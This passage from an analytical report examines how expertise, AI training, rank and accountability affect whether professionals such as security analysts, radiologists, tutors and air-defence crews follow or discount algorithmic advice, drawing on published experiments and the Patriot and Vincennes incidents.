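An analyst who ignored the advice would have a weight of zero, and one who adopted it completely would have a weight of one. The measure is more sensitive than a count of changed answers because it records shifts too small to alter a yes-or-no decision.

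A low weight does not by itself show distrust of machines. If the analyst would also move a third of the way towards a colleague's estimate, the source effect is zero. Most people give other people's advice too little weight. Someone who receives an estimate from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with their own, a weight of 50%, but people typically move only 30–35% of the way.

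### Seventy security professionals

In their fourth experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 American national security professionals, mostly government employees or contractors. A government employee recruited the professionals through national security email lists. The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the online workers did, but averaged only 3.7 on a seven-point scale where 7 meant several times a day.

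All participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events, then received advice and could revise their answers. Everyone saw the same numbers as advice, but some read that they came from an algorithm. The others read that the weight estimate came from another person and that the probabilities were the average estimates of forecasters in a tournament. More accurate forecasts earned more entries in a prize draw.

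| Question | Advice | What happened | Error of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No: it delivered 76,230 | 0.08 |
| Would a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Would Britain formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

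The last column gives Brier scores, a standard measure of forecasting error that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). For a yes-or-no event, the score is twice the squared distance between the forecast and the result, so the advice on Tesla scored 2 × 0.2² = 0.08.

The online workers gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both sources, giving it less than the 30% weight usual in earlier studies. Overall, the two groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations in the weight they gave to advice.

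Discounting advice seems to have made the professionals less accurate. They did about as well as the online workers when the advice came from people, but worse when it came from an algorithm, because the online workers made better use of the algorithm's advice.

However, the evidence for that loss of accuracy comes from only three events, one of which the advice got badly wrong. Anyone who copied the advice exactly would have had an average error of 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time. If the sanctions had come three days later, the advice would have had an average error of 0.18. The online workers evidently gained by moving towards the algorithm's numbers, but with different events the professionals might have done better by sticking to their own estimates.

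Besides having more expertise, the professionals were on average seven years older than the online workers and more often men (96% against 49%). Security expertise should not have helped with the photograph or the Tesla forecast. The main test pools all four tasks, so it does not show that the professionals discounted advice most on the subjects they knew best. They may have discounted it because they were confident people in general.

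### Discounting machines or discounting everyone

The professionals behaved much like the West Point cadets, who changed their answers less often than the public whether the adviser was a machine or a human. Logg and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts. A general resistance to advice would explain all three results without any special distrust of algorithms.

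The professionals showed a smaller source effect than the online workers, but this may be partly a floor effect. In the researchers' first experiment, members of the public gave a weight of 45% to advice from an algorithm and 30% to advice from other people, a ratio of one and a half. If professionals gave human advice a weight of 10%, the same ratio would raise the weight of algorithmic advice only to 15%. A study with so few professionals would almost certainly miss a difference of five percentage points.

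People can also prefer machine advice and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that their advice came either from one random person or from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 34% and the person 24%, but they should have given the algorithm nearly 100% and the person about 50%. Underweighting the algorithm counts as algorithm aversion under the strict definition, even though participants preferred it to the person.

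### What intelligence analysts reported and what they did

Professionals may also misjudge how much they rely on a machine. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, describes two experiments with people who did similar work for a living.

In one study, 75 analysts with a background in satellite imagery counted four-door cars in four blurred images, and 47 finished the task. They had an average of eight years' experience. An AI offered a count, either as a single number or with a table of statistics from six models, which the analysts could use to identify the best model. Hood added random errors to the AI's counts, so they were right on average but not in each case. This let Hood measure reliance separately from accuracy, by how close an analyst's answer was to the AI's.

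Analysts who saw only the single number reported relying on the AI somewhat more than those who saw the table, although the difference was borderline significant. Their answers were not significantly closer to the AI's, and they were less accurate, missing the correct count by about 6.1 on average, compared with 3.9 for analysts who saw the table.

The other experiment involved 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who counted errors in passages of text. Those who received the simple output again reported more reliance (3.9 against 3.3), and this time the difference was clearly significant. As before, their behavior did not show more reliance. Hood's list of key findings gives the opposite direction for reported reliance, but the detailed results of both experiments show it was higher with the simple output.

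The first experiment had 47 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in actual reliance. In the second, Hood let half of the participants choose their format, and 89% of them finished, compared with 45% of those who had no choice. The people who finished without a choice may therefore have been unusually diligent. Still, the repeated mismatch is a good reason not to accept an official's own account of how much they use an AI.

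Neither experiment included members of the public or a human adviser, so the experiments cannot show that expertise caused the mismatch or that analysts treat machines differently from colleagues. In another pair of experiments, Hood made online workers feel like experts or novices at choosing which films to produce. The "novices" accepted more of an AI's recommendations when the format of the recommendations changed between practice and the real task, while the "experts" were largely unaffected. This suggests that merely feeling like an expert can change how people use advice, but the task had no objectively right answers, so the results don't show whose decisions were better.

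Civil servants may also defer to only some advice. In a 2022 study of public-sector decisions, cited by Horowitz and Kahn, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following an algorithm when its advice fits a stereotype. An average can hide this behaviour. If half the advice is welcome, an official who gives it a weight of 60% and ignores the rest has the same average weight as an ordinary person who gives all advice a weight of 30%.

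### Doctors with more and less experience

Medicine provides better evidence about skill, because cases usually have right answers and doctors have clear levels of training. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

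| Experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to reach the right answer. The two groups did equally well when the AI was right. In this study, experience reduced automation bias, with no sign that it increased algorithm aversion. But even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

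On these figures, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% of the last 40 mammograms correctly, compared with 70% if they had copied the AI every time. They followed it when it was wrong, and they departed from it in about a fifth of the cases when it was right.

Two other studies found that experience protects against wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, people with more experience were less prone to being misled by the AI and to holding on to a wrong diagnosis despite it. On an index of the first error, where values above 1 mean that the AI was misleading people towards wrong diagnoses, medical students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11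 years' experience scored 0.9. A similar index of the second error fell from 1.1 to 0.68.

That last result suggests that experts can avoid bad advice without ignoring all advice, but other studies do find a trade-off. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

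*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) illustrates how large the trade-off between resisting wrong advice and accepting correct advice might be. Misleading advice lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points in a dermatology task for professionals and by 17 points in an art task for non-experts. The professionals kept a correct answer despite wrong advice about 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the non-experts. But they switched to correct advice only about 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The tasks were different, so expertise may not explain these gaps. Within the art task, however, the people who did best when the AI was misleading tended to do worse when it was right.

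Skill measured within a public sample seems to matter less. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) had about 1,500 people estimate the size of crowds in photographs. More accurate participants did not rely significantly more or less on an algorithm than less accurate ones. But participants gave more weight to advice on harder pictures, and the increase was nearly four percentage points larger when the advice came from an algorithm. Experts may therefore rely less on machines partly because they find the same task easier. If so, they would probably rely on machines more in a crisis that is unfamiliar even to them.

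### When the adviser is a language model

Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which could make wrong answers more persuasive. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written cases of possible breast cancer. Each case came with a ChatGPT-generated risk estimate that either agreed with expert opinion or clearly contradicted it.

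Wrong AI risk estimates reduced the share of correct treatment decisions from 77% to 45% among residents early in their training, but only from 91% to 89% among advanced residents. When the patient had cancer and the AI underestimated the risk, the junior residents made the right decision only 48% of the time.

The advanced residents distinguished good AI advice from bad rather than distrusting all of it, as expected if they could check it. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 5 in correct estimates and 1 in wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the early residents. Each group had only ten people, though. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, so subtler errors might have misled the advanced residents too.

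People with professional training but no greater skill behave differently. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, sometimes with advice from GPT-4, which was right in 80% of the cases. Without AI, the tutors did no better than the online participants. The table gives each group's errors, averaged over the four interface versions that included advice.

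| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without advice, on cases the AI got wrong | 52% | 54% |
| Errors with the AI's wrong advice | 70% | 80% |
| Errors without advice, on cases the AI got right | 25% | 22% |
| Errors with the AI's correct advice | 18% | 11% |
| Overall accuracy with AI | 72% | 75% |

Wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by 18 percentage points and the online participants' by 26. Correct advice lowered their error rates by 7 and 11 points, respectively. Both kinds of advice therefore affected the tutors less, as happens when people discount advice without being able to judge it. The tutors' average age was 22, so their confidence may have come from training rather than long experience.

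Written reasons made both the tutors and the online participants follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI gave reasons without highlighting the relevant words, the two groups no longer differed significantly in either kind of error. A persuasive explanation may weaken whatever protection professional confidence provides.

Specialists may also gain less from correct advice because they already know the answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. But in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI that looks for collapsed lungs, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases.

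### Does knowing about AI help?

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had all been trained in AI. According to the trial's registration (Akhtar 2025, *Trust or Verify?*), the course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model, as reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

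Doctors trained in AI each diagnosed six cases. One group could see AI suggestions without deliberate errors, while the other could see suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Training in AI did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. It might still have helped, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

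Other evidence on AI knowledge is mixed. In Horowitz and Kahn's data, switching after AI advice rose and then fell as people's AI background increased, but AI background did not protect people from wrong advice in the comparison with West Point. In the experiment on security professionals, the more certain people were that they knew what an algorithm is, the less weight they gave to advice from both algorithms and humans. Those who were more certain may have been confident in general, or they may have overestimated their knowledge.

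Knowing how AI works is also different from knowing when a particular system fails. Participants in the North Korea experiment who had seen their AI make an absurd error in practice seldom followed a similar error later, although most had no relevant expertise. A commander might therefore learn more from a list of a warning system's past false alarms than from a course on neural networks.

### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

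Military accidents offer a rough check on these experiments. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are similar air-defence systems. Both can identify an approaching aircraft or missile and, in their most automated modes, fire at it unless a human intervenes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services use them.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in its fully automatic mode, and a human operator with formal control confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target instead of correcting the error.

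The operators had several reasons to trust the Patriot system. It had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because a crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of teaching judgement. The operators were therefore experienced in following a procedure, which is a different skill from recognising when it has gone wrong.

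The Navy preferred human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do it manually. Yet the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the crew of the *Vincennes* did not seem to recognise the information in front of them, though people often describe the crew as overriding a correct machine. On this account, the case is a weaker example of algorithm aversion, since someone who misreads a display under extreme stress has not decided to distrust it. The crew still relied too little on a system that was right.

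Both crews had trained on their equipment, yet they made opposite errors, which suggests that an organisation's procedures can matter more than its operators' expertise. But accidents are poor evidence of how often each error occurs, because nobody investigates the thousands of times a crew correctly follows or correctly ignores a machine. The two accidents also happened 15 years apart and in different circumstances. A Navy manual that warns crews about faulty identification equipment dates from 1991, so it cannot show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier.

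### Rank and blame

None of these studies isolates the effect of rank. The war-college officers trusted AI less than cadets did, but they were also older and more experienced. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (*AI bias may impair accuracy*) that people are less prone to automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability seems likely to have this effect if superiors judge how carefully people decided, but less likely if they ask only whether people followed the approved system.

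Suppose a commander would receive four times as much blame for overriding a correct recommendation as for following a wrong one. A commander who cared only about blame would override the machine only when the chance that it was wrong exceeded 80%, the point at which

0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4.

Suppose an officer wants to minimise blame. If following a wrong recommendation and rejecting a correct one brought equal blame, the officer would reject any recommendation with more than a 50% chance of being wrong. If following a wrong recommendation brought four times as much blame, that threshold would be 20%. The same officer, with the same knowledge and information, could therefore look deferential in one army and sceptical in another because the two assign blame differently.

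Researchers could test this by requiring some officers to justify every recommendation they override, others to justify every one they accept, and others to justify both. The effect might be larger among senior officers, who have more to lose. An ordinary survey would miss it because respondents aren't accountable to anyone for their choices.

### When does lower deference mean lower accuracy?

Of the four kinds of expertise, skill at the task has the clearest benefit. Skilled clinicians follow wrong advice less often than novices, and in several studies they use correct advice just as well. People with subject knowledge or professional training but no greater skill appear to make the opposite error of discounting advice that would have helped them. The security professionals and the tutors fit this pattern. Knowledge of AI has no consistent link to either error, and the effect of rank probably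 depends on which mistakes an organisation punishes.

Whether a less deferential group makes better decisions also depends on the machine's accuracy. Suppose the group makes w percentage points fewer errors when the machine is wrong, but r points more when it is right. If the machine is right in a share a of cases, the group is more accurate overall only when

(1 − a) × w > a × r, or a < w ÷ (w + r).

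The tutors' error rate was 10 percentage points lower than the online participants' when GPT-4 was wrong and about 7.3 points higher when it was right. They would have been more accurate overall only if GPT-4 had been right less than about 58% of the time (10 ÷ 17.3). It was right 80% of the time, so their scepticism made them less accurate. With an adviser that was right half the time, like the one in the aircraft task, the same scepticism would have made them more accurate. The very experienced radiologists did at least as well as the novices whether the AI was right or wrong, so they would not have done worse at any level of AI accuracy.

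The formula gives every error equal weight, which is reasonable for judging praise but not for a missile warning. If following a wrong recommendation did ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the tutors' habits would be better whenever the machine was right less than about 93% of the time. A government that wants its officers to defer less therefore needs to know how reliable its system is and how much more harm one kind of error would do than the other.
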